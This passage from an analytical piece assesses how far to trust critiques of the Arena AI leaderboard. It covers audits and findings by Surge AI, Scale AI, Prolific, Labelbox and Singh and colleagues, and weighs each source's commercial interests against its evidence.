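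Surge AI's audit does poorly on all three, because the company hasn't released the votes behind its 52% figure, nobody has repeated the work, and the result suits its business. Readers also can't know whether Surge AI carried out other audits and published the most damaging one. If it did, chance alone would have raised the figure only slightly, since the worst of ten random samples of 500 votes would on average exceed the true rate by about three percentage points. Choosing an unfavourable subject or period could raise it much more. There is no sign that Surge AI did this, and it could remove the doubt by releasing the votes and its judges' verdicts.

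Scale AI does better because it has published a detailed method and some awkward results, including its users' preference for long answers and their low opinion of its part-owner's model, though it hasn't released Showdown's votes for others to recount. The finding about length is especially credible because Arena's researchers found the same thing among their own voters, and both companies would have preferred to find that voters ignored length.

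Prolific's researchers also published a finding that demographic differences had little effect on the top of the ranking, which weakens the case for buying Prolific's product. Their finding that age affects the ranking suits Prolific better and rests mainly on its own panel, so it needs independent confirmation more.

Labelbox offers the least evidence about its own raters, but Singh and colleagues' figures partly support its suspicion that some developers receive more of Arena's data than others. The figures don't show that commercial ties caused the difference, and Arena's practice of showing leading models more often could explain much of it.

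Singh and colleagues need the same scrutiny, because Cohere would benefit if Arena showed its models more often and restricted its larger competitors. They disclosed that interest at length, used a good deal of public data and listed the weaknesses of their method. Their counts of battles and retired models are stronger evidence than their simulated gains, which depend on assumptions. Arena changed several of its rules, which suggests that some of the complaints had merit.

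Arena has released more for critics to examine than any of the labelling companies has, including samples of its votes and the code that computes its ranking. But Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so outsiders can't check the part of its business that raises the most suspicion.

Arena has also published results that are awkward for it, such as the strong effect of style on votes and the weak relationship between popularity and factual accuracy. These results are more believable than its general assurances, though publishing them was not entirely against its interests. Arena reported the weak relationship when it was launching a factuality ranking, which would have had little purpose if votes already measured accuracy.

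In its October funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, Arena said that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on that role. It could support this claim by showing, beside each model's score, how many private versions the developer had tested and whether the developer was a paying customer. Surge AI, Scale AI, Labelbox and Prolific could also label the customers in their own rankings.
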